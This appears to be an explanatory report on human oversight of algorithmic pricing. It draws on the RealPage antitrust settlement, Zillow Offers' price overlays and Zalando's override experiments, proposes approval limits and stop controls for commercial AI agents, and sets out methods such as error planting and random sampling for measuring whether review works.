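Under the settlement in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage can offer auto-accept only if each landlord sets its own limits. The landlord must choose a single percentage that limits both daily rises and daily falls. Recommendations must also be able to go as far below the floor as above the ceiling. These terms should reduce the bias towards higher rents, but they don't require anyone to look at the results, so a landlord could set its limits once and auto-accept every rent for years without breaching them.

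### When escalation encourages acceptance

An analyst normally escalates a case hoping that someone with more expertise will correct a mistake, but the person who receives it may have a reason to want the recommendation accepted.

RealPage's pricing advisers help landlords decide on rents, review recommendations and choose software settings. The settlement bars RealPage from rewarding its employees for getting landlords to accept recommended rents. It also bars RealPage from rewarding landlords who accept them, and from impeding or discouraging overrides in any way. These terms show which practices the government wanted to rule out, but they are not evidence that advisers pressed landlords to accept, because RealPage agreed to them without admitting wrongdoing.

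Suppose the software recommends $2,050 for a fourth-floor flat, and the building's manager thinks this is too high because the lift has been broken for a month. She contacts an adviser. If the adviser can add the broken lift to the data or mark the flat as a special case, they may correct the error. If the adviser can only explain why the model is usually right, the manager will probably give up. An adviser who is paid more when managers accept recommendations may also tell the manager's boss that she keeps rejecting them. The firm could record each of these cases as a resolved escalation.

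A firm can judge whether escalation gives people control over its pricing model by checking what changed after past escalations. If analysts nearly always changed their minds and nobody ever changed the model, its data or its settings, escalation is probably overcoming analysts' objections rather than correcting the model. But the model may have been right each time, so someone independent of the vendor should check a few of the cases.

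Firms can use the reasons analysts give for overrides to correct the model or to pressure analysts into accepting its recommendations. The settlement lets landlords record in RealPage's software why they rejected a recommendation. Having to write reasons that nobody reads just makes it more trouble to disagree, but if someone reads them and learns, for example, that lifts matter, the model may improve.

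Some firms check only the changes analysts make to the software's prices. At Zalando, pricing managers must approve category managers' overrides, but the algorithm's own prices take effect without their approval. This may be sensible if overrides are riskier than recommendations, but it means that analysts need a second person's approval only when they disagree with the software.

### RealPage's defence and the state of the cases

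The best argument for RealPage is that landlords always had a choice. The law firm Clifford Chance (2024) pointed out that the complaint against RealPage uses "recommendations" or a variant more than 125 times. The complaint also describes property managers choosing "every morning" whether to accept the recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or override.

That matters legally because it makes an agreement on prices among landlords harder to show, but it is weaker evidence that anyone was exercising judgment. The hotel managers Garcia and colleagues studied had the same three choices and mostly left the old price in place because they were busy.

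It is also unclear who decided whether to accept the software's recommendations. Pinnacle, one of the property managers in the lawsuit, said that it does not make that decision for the properties it manages, according to Bisnow's *6 Major Landlords Accused Of Anticompetitive Behavior In DOJ’s Reinvigorated RealPage Investigation*. If a building's owner and its property manager each assume that the other reviews the rents, nobody may be reviewing them.

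A federal judge approved the Justice Department's antitrust settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. A monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years, or up to four and a half if the government extends the term.

In September 2026, the states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement had made their claims moot (Monterose, 2026, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Nine states have settled with two of the landlords, Greystar and LivCor, for $7 million each (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7 Million Settlement with Property Management Company LivCor*).

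Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million in that litigation, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026).

### Zillow Offers

In 2018 Zillow, the US property website, began buying houses for cash, renovating them and reselling them. In November 2021 it announced that it would close this business, Zillow Offers, saying it had been "unable to predict future pricing of homes" accurately enough. Investors then sued, and they partly blame managers who raised the algorithm's offers.

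The court orders in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026) summarise the investors' complaint. At first, Zillow based its offers on an algorithm and on advice from specialist pricing analysts. By early 2021 it was falling behind its competitors and far from its target of buying 5,000 houses a month. It then began Project Ketchup, in which purchasing managers allegedly added "overlays" of up to 7% to the algorithm's prices. Its purchases more than doubled in a single quarter.

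The change also allegedly shifted human judgment from individual houses to many houses at once. An analyst who adjusts the offer for one house may know that its roof leaks. An overlay applies the same belief about the market to many houses, so if the belief is wrong, all of those offers are wrong. The court's summary does not mention whether analysts could still lower an offer that an overlay had raised. If they couldn't, Zillow had lost a check on its offers while its purchases were speeding up.

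Zillow Group gives its own account in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the US Supreme Court to hear its case.

| Question | Zillow's account | Investors' allegations |
|---|---|---|
| Why did people raise the offers? | House prices were rising so fast that Zillow might have offered sellers too little | Zillow wanted to catch up with its competitors |
| Why did purchases grow in 2021? | Better pricing models and strong demand, according to its statements that year | The overlays raised its offers |
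| Why did it lose money? | The market slowed in summer 2021, and the earlier adjustments became too high | It had overpaid for houses, and a renovation backlog left it holding them for longer |

Zillow and the investors agree that people adjusted the algorithm's prices and Zillow paid more for houses than it could resell them for. They disagree about the reasons and whether Zillow misled shareholders.

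The adjustments may well have begun as a correction. Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed* reports that the court documents allege Zillow missed its purchase targets because the algorithms underestimated how fast house prices were rising. Higher offers would have been a reasonable response, but the same overlay can be ruinous in a different market.

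Suppose the algorithm values a house at $300,000 and managers add 7%, for an offer of $321,000. If prices rise by 2% a month, the house is worth about $324,700 four months later. If they rise by only 0.5% a month, it is worth about $306,000, and the firm loses about $15,000 before repair costs.

Zillow also had to wait for a house to sell before it knew whether its offer had been too high. A company that buys 5,000 houses a month and takes four months to resell each one would buy 20,000 before it knew how the first ones had turned out. The investors allege that Zillow cut the work it gave contractors and the rates it paid them, so many turned down new jobs and the backlog grew. If so, Zillow was waiting longer for feedback while buying more houses.

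When it closed the business, Zillow said it had overpaid for nearly 18,000 houses and would write down their value by as much as $569 million, according to the district court's summary. It also laid off a quarter of its staff. The write-down averages about $32,000 per house. Around the same time, Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 houses for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. A 7% overlay on a house at that price would be $28,000. These rough averages suggest that overlays could explain a good part of the loss but not all of it, particularly as managers allegedly added 7% at most.

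One warning sign was visible from outside the company. On 31 October 2021, KeyBanc analysts reported that Zillow was listing 66% of its houses for less than it had paid. Zillow argues that the report repeated older news, while the appeals court found evidence that few people had known about it. Either way, Zillow could have counted these houses itself every week. It was able to stop the system, and paused new purchases in mid-October, but by then it already owned, or had agreed to buy, thousands of houses at prices it couldn't recover.

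No court has decided whether Zillow misled its investors. The district court allowed the case to proceed as a class action in 2024, and the appeals court upheld that decision in September 2025. In June 2026 Zillow asked the Supreme Court to review it. The judge has scheduled the trial for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. The jury will judge what Zillow told shareholders, not the quality of its pricing controls.

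### Losing the skill to judge prices

If a firm relies on its analysts to take over pricing in an emergency, they need to be able to set prices. But they get little practice when software sets nearly all of the firm's prices. A hotel analyst who used to set the rates for every weekend learned which events filled the hotel and how guests reacted to a higher rate. Her successor may have seen thousands of rates set by the software without ever having to choose one.

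Staff turnover makes this worse. If a fifth of a ten-person team leaves each year, and experienced people are as likely to leave as anyone else, only about three of the original ten will be left after five years. The firm may not notice, because the team is the same size and still approves prices on time.

None of the pricing studies described here tested analysts' unaided judgment before and after years of automation, so they can't show how quickly the skill fades. The closest evidence is Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters, whose judgment improved with practice when a weaker AI gave them a reason to examine each case. That fits the idea that people learn by making decisions, but the experiment was too short to show whether they lose the skill when they stop.

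Analysts may keep their pricing skills and rely less on the software if they set some prices before seeing the software's. A firm with 5,000 prices could ask each analyst to set ten a week this way. Some of these should be ordinary cases, because most of the rates analysts have to set in an outage will be normal ones. If they price only festivals and leave ordinary days to the software, they may lose their sense of what a normal rate is.

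Keeping analysts in practice at manual pricing costs money, and some skills are not worth keeping. A firm that can restore last week's prices during an outage and lose very little may not need analysts who can price the whole catalogue by hand, but it still needs someone who can tell when last week's prices are wrong.

### How airlines and retailers describe human control

Delta says its analysts oversee Fetcherr's technology, which it describes as a decision-support tool. That could mean the analysts approve each price or only see a weekly summary.

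Analysts at a large airline can't check every flight. An airline with 6,000 departures a day that sells tickets a year ahead has about 2.2 million flights on sale. If 200 analysts each checked 100 flights a day, they would cover less than 1% of them daily. At that scale, oversight has to consist mostly of setting limits, watching totals and investigating exceptions. Passengers learn little about how well any of that works from being told that "our analysts oversee the prices".

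Delta's reported plan to extend the technology from 20% to 100% of domestic ticket pricing would give its analysts five times as many automated prices to oversee. It would also free the time they spend setting the other 80% by hand. Control could improve or worsen, depending on how they used that time. If Delta cut the team because of the time saved, each remaining analyst would have more prices to oversee and fewer colleagues to consult.

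Zalando's arrangement is easier to assess because Huelden and colleagues describe exactly what its managers can do. Managers can only lower prices, so if the algorithm sets a coat's price far too low, they can't correct it with an override. Zalando limits this risk with guardrails, but a retailer with the same rule would overstate its managers' power if it said only that they could override prices.

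The most useful facts for an outsider to know about any firm's pricing would be which prices take effect without approval, how many of those prices people changed last month, and how quickly the firm could restore the previous prices.

### AI agents that carry out commercial tasks

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as email, a web browser or a payment system. A retailer might ask one to restock its garden furniture. The agent could compare suppliers, negotiate a discount, place the order and set the shelf price.

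Guardrails on price are not enough for such a system. A price floor limits only the price, but an agent can also promise a delivery date, accept a supplier's terms or email a customer list to the wrong company. The firm therefore has to decide which kinds of action need approval, as well as set limits on their size.

Requiring approval for every action would overwhelm the reviewers. Suppose a firm's agents complete 50 tasks a day, each with 40 actions. If a person spends 30 seconds on each action, the reviews take nearly 17 hours a day. A firm with one reviewer will get careless approvals or turn the requests off. If the firm requires approval only for the 5% of actions that commit money or can't be undone, the reviewer gets 100 requests a day and can spend four minutes on each.

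One sensible division would be:

| Action | Control |
|---|---|
| Read a price list or draft an email | No approval, but keep a log |
| Change a price within guardrails | No approval, if the firm can restore the old price |
| Place an order or issue a refund | Approval above a set amount, plus a limit on the daily total |
| Sign a contract, share customer data or change the agent's own limits | Approval every time |

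The daily total matters because an agent can spend a large sum while keeping each order under the limit. If orders under €500 need no approval, an agent can place 40 orders of €490 and spend €19,600. A fault that makes it repeat an order could cause this without any attempt to avoid the limit.

The payment system should enforce these limits itself. An agent told not to spend more than €500 can still do so, for example if it misreads the instruction. The approval screen should also show the order as the payment system will process it, not just the agent's description, and include the total, which Citibank's warning left out.

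In the studies of approval described here, people reviewed separate recommendations rather than a long series of an agent's actions. The nearest recent evidence is the labelling experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which people corrected fewer mistakes when corrections took extra effort. Refusing an agent's request may take much more effort than correcting a label, because the person may then have to finish the task by hand. Firms should therefore expect some people to approve actions they doubt, and could reduce the problem by letting them correct the agent and have it try again.

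Stopping an agent is also harder than freezing a price. If someone halts the garden-furniture task halfway through, the agent may have cancelled the old supplier without confirming the new one. A useful stop button would also list the commitments the agent has already made and to whom.

### When giving up discretion is sound

A firm can take pricing decisions away from its staff without losing control. Staff overrides sometimes do more harm than good, as they did at one of the spare-parts retailers. Analysts who no longer make thousands of routine decisions also have more time to look for faults that affect the whole catalogue.

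Zillow's investors say managers used overlays to raise the algorithm's offers and overpaid in order to buy more houses. If that is right, banning overlays would have saved money. Zillow says the overlays at first corrected an algorithm that offered too little, in which case a ban would have made the company miss good purchases. In both accounts, managers needed a reason to remove the overlays when the market slowed. If each overlay had carried an expiry date, someone would have had to consider whether it was still justified.

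What separates delegation from loss of control is how much damage a fault can do before the firm ends it:

*loss ≈ loss per hour × (hours to notice + hours to stop) + cost of repair*

Suppose a pricing fault that costs a retailer €2,000 an hour begins at 6 p.m. on a Friday. One retailer doesn't allow overrides, but every hour a separate program compares its margins with the previous day's, and a manager on call can restore the old prices within another hour. It loses about €4,000, plus the cost of repair. A second retailer lets 20 analysts override any price, but they don't work weekends, and only the IT department can halt the automated price updates. The analysts notice the fault at 9 a.m. on Monday, and the IT department stops it at noon. By then the retailer has lost €132,000, even though its staff had far more discretion over prices.

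Some systems do damage too fast for any person to stop. Knight Capital's trading system lost about $10 million a minute. At that speed, a firm can't safely rely on calling a manager, and needs a limit that halts the system automatically.

The formula also leaves out mistakes that a firm can't reverse. Zillow couldn't return a house to the seller. A limit on how many unsold houses it may own would probably protect such a business better than having someone approve each purchase, because the approver wouldn't find out for months which offers had been too high.

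## How to measure whether oversight works

### What ordinary records leave out

Suppose a hotel's system recommends €140 for ten rooms. An analyst changes the price to €160 and sells eight of them, for €1,280. At €140 the hotel might have sold all ten, for €1,400, or the same eight, for €1,120. The hotel can't tell from its records whether the override gained €160 or lost €120, because it never offered the rooms at €140.

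A related difficulty, which statisticians call the *selective labels problem*, is that a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. A lender learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the problem gets harder when the decision-maker had information missing from the records. This applies to an analyst who knows something the records don't include.

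Error logs have a similar gap. In the example of 10,000 recommendations, the log would contain the 56 errors that reviewers corrected, but not the 24 they let through or the 20 that nobody flagged. If the flags became less accurate, the log would get shorter and the system would seem to have improved.

Comparing revenue with last year's is of limited use in judging a new system. Laage, Frejinger and colleagues (2021) write in *Assessing the Impact* that airlines often rely on this comparison or on one with a similar market. The improvement airlines hope to detect may be only 1% to 3% of revenue, and ordinary variation can be larger than that.

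### A supervisor who never finds out

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a supervisor who decides case by case whether to act, for instance whether to order a biopsy. She has her own opinion and the machine's, but doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is. She finds out whether she was right, and updates her belief about the machine, only when she acts.

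In a pricing version, the machine flags suspicious prices, and acting means investigating one. Suppose the firm's tool is one of these two, but the analyst doesn't know which:

| | Better tool | Worse tool |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong prices it flags | 80% | 60% |
| Share of sound prices it flags | 5% | 10% |

If a flagged price turns out to be wrong, the odds that she has the better tool rise by a factor of 80/60, or 1.33. A false alarm halves them. When 1% of prices are wrong, even the better tool raises about six false alarms for every error it finds, so seven typical investigations multiply the odds by

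*1.33 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.02*

She therefore loses trust in the better tool. Its main advantage is that it flags fewer sound prices, but she gives it no credit for flags it didn't raise.

Once a supervisor distrusts the tool, she investigates only the prices that look odd to her. Some turn out to be sound prices that the tool hadn't flagged, so its record improves and she starts following its flags again. Then false alarms reduce her trust again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when intervention is rarely warranted, a supervisor's belief about a machine that is better than she is can keep changing this way forever.

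A supervisor with a worse machine can make the opposite mistake and become permanently convinced that it is better. This may happen if acting is right often enough, because she sees the machine's successes but not the cases it missed.

The model does not show how many real supervisors get stuck. It also assumes that acting always reveals the truth, but pricing analysts often don't learn whether a price was right even after changing it. Still, the model suggests that it would help to investigate some prices that the tool hasn't flagged and the analyst doesn't find suspicious.

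### Blocking overrides at random

Blocking a random share of overrides, as Zalando did, shows what overrides are worth on average, though not whether any particular one was right.

Zalando randomly assigned products, rather than shoppers, to the two groups. Huelden and colleagues explain that assigning shoppers would have meant charging them different prices for the same item, which most online retailers consider unethical. Blocking some overrides can also change other prices. In Zalando's larger experiment, prices rose on the products whose overrides it blocked but fell very slightly across the whole treated range. Huelden and colleagues believe the algorithm was balancing the overall price level. A firm that measured only those products would miss the effect on the rest of the range.

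An airline can compare results with and without its analysts by alternating between the two, since it can't run the same flight both ways. *Proving the performance of a new revenue management system* (Talluri, Castejon and colleagues, 2009) describes a nine-month test at the Spanish airline Iberia on flights in ten markets. In some weeks, analysts managed the flights with the existing system. In other weeks, a new system ran unsupervised and the analysts were not allowed to intervene. The systems switched on Mondays so that most business travellers would fly out and back under the same one, and the researchers removed Easter from the data.

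The nine-month test turned out to be too short because it eventually compared four systems, which left about nine weeks of data for each. Demand on flights four weeks apart also differed too much to compare directly. The analysts knew about the test and probably worked harder than usual. Because the new system used a different algorithm, the comparison couldn't isolate what the analysts contributed. A cleaner test of oversight would run the same system with and without the analysts.

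In 2016, United Airlines tested how changing its demand forecasts affected results. Bacon's *4 metrics for measuring airline revenue performance* quotes United's president, Scott Kirby, describing the test. United left the forecasts alone in one group of markets, doubled forecast local demand in another, and raised forecasts of both local and connecting demand by 20% in a third. The results differed by only 0.2%. Kirby gave no margin of error, so the test doesn't prove that the changes had no effect, but it is a reason not to judge analysts by how much they adjust forecasts. According to Bacon, most airlines never run such tests.

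A firm that can't randomise can estimate what it would have earned without a change. Laage and colleagues did this for Air Canada, using data from routes that a system change didn't affect to predict what the affected routes would have earned without it. In periods when nothing had changed, their best model's total was within 1% of the actual total, and in simulations they could accurately estimate effects of about 2%. An airline could use the same method after suspending overrides on some routes, but it probably wouldn't detect its analysts' contribution if they add only 0.5% to revenue.

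Some experiments compare pricing software with people who set prices by hand. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) reports 23 such tests during Zalando's sales campaigns, covering 6.2 million articles. The algorithm raised profit by 6%, and Zalando put it into regular use. The tests lasted a week on average, so they leave the same doubt about unsold stock as the earlier experiments. They are evidence for letting the algorithm set campaign prices, but not for or against having someone check its work.

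### Sampling the recommendations nobody flagged

Blocking overrides reveals nothing about errors that nobody touched. To estimate those, a firm has to check some unflagged recommendations at random.

In the running example, 20 of the 9,425 unflagged recommendations are wrong, so a sample of 500 will contain about one error and may well contain none. If it contains none, the highest error rate *u* that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that would give a clean sample 5% of the time:

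*(1 − u)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so u ≈ 3/500 = 0.6%*

That is about 57 errors across all the unflagged recommendations, nearly three times the real number. The sample shows only that the flags probably catch at least 58% of errors (80 out of 137), though the firm might believe they catch every one.

More samples narrow the range. After 13 weeks the firm will have checked 6,500 recommendations and found about 14 errors. That implies about 20 unflagged errors a week, with a 95% range of roughly 11 to 34, provided the error rate has stayed the same.

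These figures also assume that whoever checks the sample is always right. The reviewers in the example miss 30% of errors and wrongly change 10% of correct prices. If they checked the sample of 500, they would wrongly object to about 50 correct prices and might miss the one real error. An audit therefore needs a slower and better-informed check than ordinary review. For example, auditors can wait for the supplier's invoice or the final booking figures.

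Random sampling is also a poor way to find expensive errors when a few mistakes cause most of the loss. Suppose the 20 unflagged errors cost €8,000 in total, of which two cost €3,550 each and the other 18 cost €50 each. The two expensive errors are among 425 recommendations with a lot of money at stake.

| How the firm picks 500 to check | Chance of including at least one expensive error | Cheap errors in the sample, on average |
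|---|---|---|
| All at random | 10% | 1 |
| All 425 with high stakes, plus 75 of the rest at random | 100% | 0.15 |

With the second method, the firm is certain to check the two errors that cause 89% of the loss, but it learns very little about the other 9,000 recommendations. It checks only 75 of them, so finding one error would suggest 120 errors in the whole group, and finding none would hardly rule that out. The firm could also misjudge the stakes. If a faulty forecast predicts almost no sales of a popular coat, the coat will look too unimportant to check. It is safer to keep a reasonable share of the sample random.

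### Planting errors

A firm can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding known errors to the prices they review. These wrong prices must look real to the reviewers, but the software must stop them from reaching customers. If the firm feeds the same errors into a test copy of the whole system, it can also see whether its rules flag them.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. If they catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 88%. In the running example, review breaks even at about 33%, so this result is enough to show that it is worth its cost. If they catch 70 of 100, the range is still 60% to 79%, so the firm might not notice a ten-point decline.

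The test also needs sound recommendations, because a reviewer can catch every error by objecting to everything. Psychologists use a measure called *d′* ("d-prime") to separate a reviewer's ability from her readiness to object:

*d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound cases objected to)*

Here *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors and objects to 10% of sound prices has a *d′* of 1.8, and so does one who catches 90% and objects to 30%. The second reviewer objects more often but is no better at telling wrong prices from sound ones.

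*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) works out how large such a test should be. For the organisation in its example, a test with 100 wrong cases and 100 sound ones estimates *d′* with a standard error of about 0.25. Raising the number of sound cases to 400 reduces the error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases when false alarms are rare. A test of that size would show that the organisation was far short of catching 90% of errors, but not how much skill it had lost in a single period.

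Planted errors can also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites a 2008 study by Bahner and colleagues in which people who had seen an automated aid make mistakes checked its advice more. Analysts who often come across planted errors may therefore become more careful, and the test would then overstate how well they do without it. This extra care may be a good reason to keep planting errors, but a firm that tests its analysts for only one week a year should expect them to do worse the rest of the year.

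The score also depends on which errors are planted. In *EduPanel*, experts caught far more of the large planted errors than of the smaller ones, so a firm could get almost any score it wanted by choosing what to plant. Planting copies of the firm's own past mistakes is fairer, but it leaves out the kinds of mistake the firm has never noticed. No pricing firm or regulator seems to have published results from planting errors in a live pricing review.

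### Hiding the recommendation

A second analyst can price a case without seeing the recommendation or the first analyst's decision. Suppose analysts who see the recommendation accept it 95% of the time, but analysts who price the same cases blind come close to it only 60% of the time. Seeing the recommendation changes the analysts' decisions, but the firm can't tell whether it corrects their mistakes or introduces new ones without comparing results.

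Random assignment makes that comparison possible. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether arrested people had to pay cash bail or could go free on a signature. The judge saw a risk-scoring tool's recommendation in a random half of 1,891 cases.

The trial had a selective labels problem, because nobody knows how the people who got cash bail would have behaved if the judge had released them on a signature. The researchers' solution works for any yes-or-no decision. Suppose a lender shows its staff a credit score for a random 1,000 of 2,000 applications:

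| | Approved | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff don't see the score | 700 | 630 | 70 |
| Staff see the score | 720 | 655 | 65 |

An error is either a loan that defaults or a refusal of someone who would have repaid. If *R* of each 1,000 applicants would repay, then

*errors = defaults + (R − loans repaid)*

The lender doesn't know *R*, so it can't calculate the number of errors in either group. But random assignment makes *R* about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when the lender subtracts one group's errors from the other's. Staff who saw the score made about 30 fewer errors, though some of that difference could be luck in groups of this size.

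In Dane County, the judge agreed with the tool in about 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation and about 76% after seeing it. The share of wrong decisions did not change. The tool's recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. These are interim results from one court and have little bearing on whether pricing tools help, but the design would suit a lender, or a wholesaler deciding whether to accept an order. For ordinary prices, a firm can publish the blind price or the assisted one at random and compare profits, though pricing 100 cases blind takes 20 hours at 12 minutes each.

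### Forecasts before and after adjustment

Forecasts are easier to evaluate than prices, because reviewers can compare both the software's forecast and the analyst's adjusted one with the same sales figure. Planners call the improvement in accuracy from the adjustment *forecast value added*.

In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Forecasters' adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones usually helped, especially when they were large. The researchers found little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked; forecasters seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for their usual bias made them more accurate, and a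 firm could do this without asking anyone to stop adjusting.

Measuring forecast accuracy is cheap and needs no experiment, yet Bacon writes in *How to forecast more accurately* that airlines don't always do it in a disciplined way. The method works less well when the forecast affects sales, as an airline's does by helping to determine which fares are on sale.

Suppose the software forecasts that 40 customers will buy a cheap fare, spread evenly over the booking period, and an analyst raises the forecast to 60. The airline sells the fare for only half the period, and 28 people buy it. The analyst was closer, because the analyst's forecast implies 30 sales for that half and the software's implies 20. Comparing the 28 sales with the full-period forecasts would make the software look closer, with an error of 12 against the analyst's 32.

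*Can demand forecast accuracy be linked to airline revenue?* proposes a measure that makes this correction by comparing the forecast with bookings only for the fares that were open at the time. It proves that, under mild assumptions, minimising this error maximises revenue, and supports the proof with simulations. An airline that scores its analysts on raw bookings could penalise those who are right.

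### Five measures

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a 2025 seminar on human oversight, states that effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. A firm needs to measure each of these separately, because a single score would not show which one had failed. A pricing team could start with five measures.

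| Measure | Where the figure comes from | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors flagged | Flags, plus a random sample of unflagged recommendations | 80 of 100 |
| Share of flagged errors corrected | Planted errors, or a careful second check of past flags | 56 of 80 |
| Harmful overrides | Random blocking, or sound cases mixed in with planted errors | About 50 |
| Time to correction | Price logs, from the moment a wrong price takes effect | Not given |
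| Money saved, net of review cost | The other measures, plus estimated losses | €11,700 |

The firm stops 56% of all errors, which is the product of the first two shares (80% × 70%). Better rules that flagged 90% of errors would raise this to 63%, while better reviewers who corrected 90% of flagged errors would raise it to 72%. The firm can't make this comparison if it knows only that 44 errors got through.

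Time to correction covers only the errors that someone eventually found. A firm could average three hours while 20 other wrong prices are still live, so it should report the average next to its estimate of undetected errors. It should also report the longest delay, because a few slow corrections can cause most of the damage.

Another useful measure is how much human review a system needs to reach a given standard. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study called READY, in which two AI systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The gap probably reflects how well each system's uncertainty estimates matched its errors, so a firm that chose a pricing tool on accuracy alone could pay for many more reviews. Some targets can't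 be reached through more review, because reviewers who correct only 70% of the errors they see can't stop 80% of errors even if they check every recommendation.

### How targets change behaviour

Managers are tempted to set targets for adherence and override rates because software counts them automatically. In the running example, reviewers change about 106 of the 575 flagged recommendations, or 18%. Suppose a manager caps the override rate at 10%.

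If the reviewers can't tell their good overrides from their bad ones, they will cut both by about the same proportion. They will correct about 31 errors instead of 56 and spoil about 27 sound prices instead of 50. The gain from review will fall from €11,700 to about €3,800, but adherence on flagged cases will rise from 82% to 90%, so the team will appear to have improved in a report that shows only adherence.

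If a firm sets a minimum override rate to prove that its analysts are paying attention, they can meet it with trivial changes. For example, an analyst who is three overrides short at the end of the week can change three prices from €120 to €121.

The judge in Dane County agreed with the tool's recommendations more often when shown them, but made no fewer mistakes. A company that bought the tool to raise adherence would have considered the higher agreement rate a success.

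A firm can also distort behaviour by rewarding any of the five measures on its own. Reviewers who earn a bonus for each planted error they catch will object more often to sound prices, so the firm should also count harmful overrides. If it rewards quick corrections, analysts may fix the easy errors first and leave a complicated fault in the cost data until the following week.
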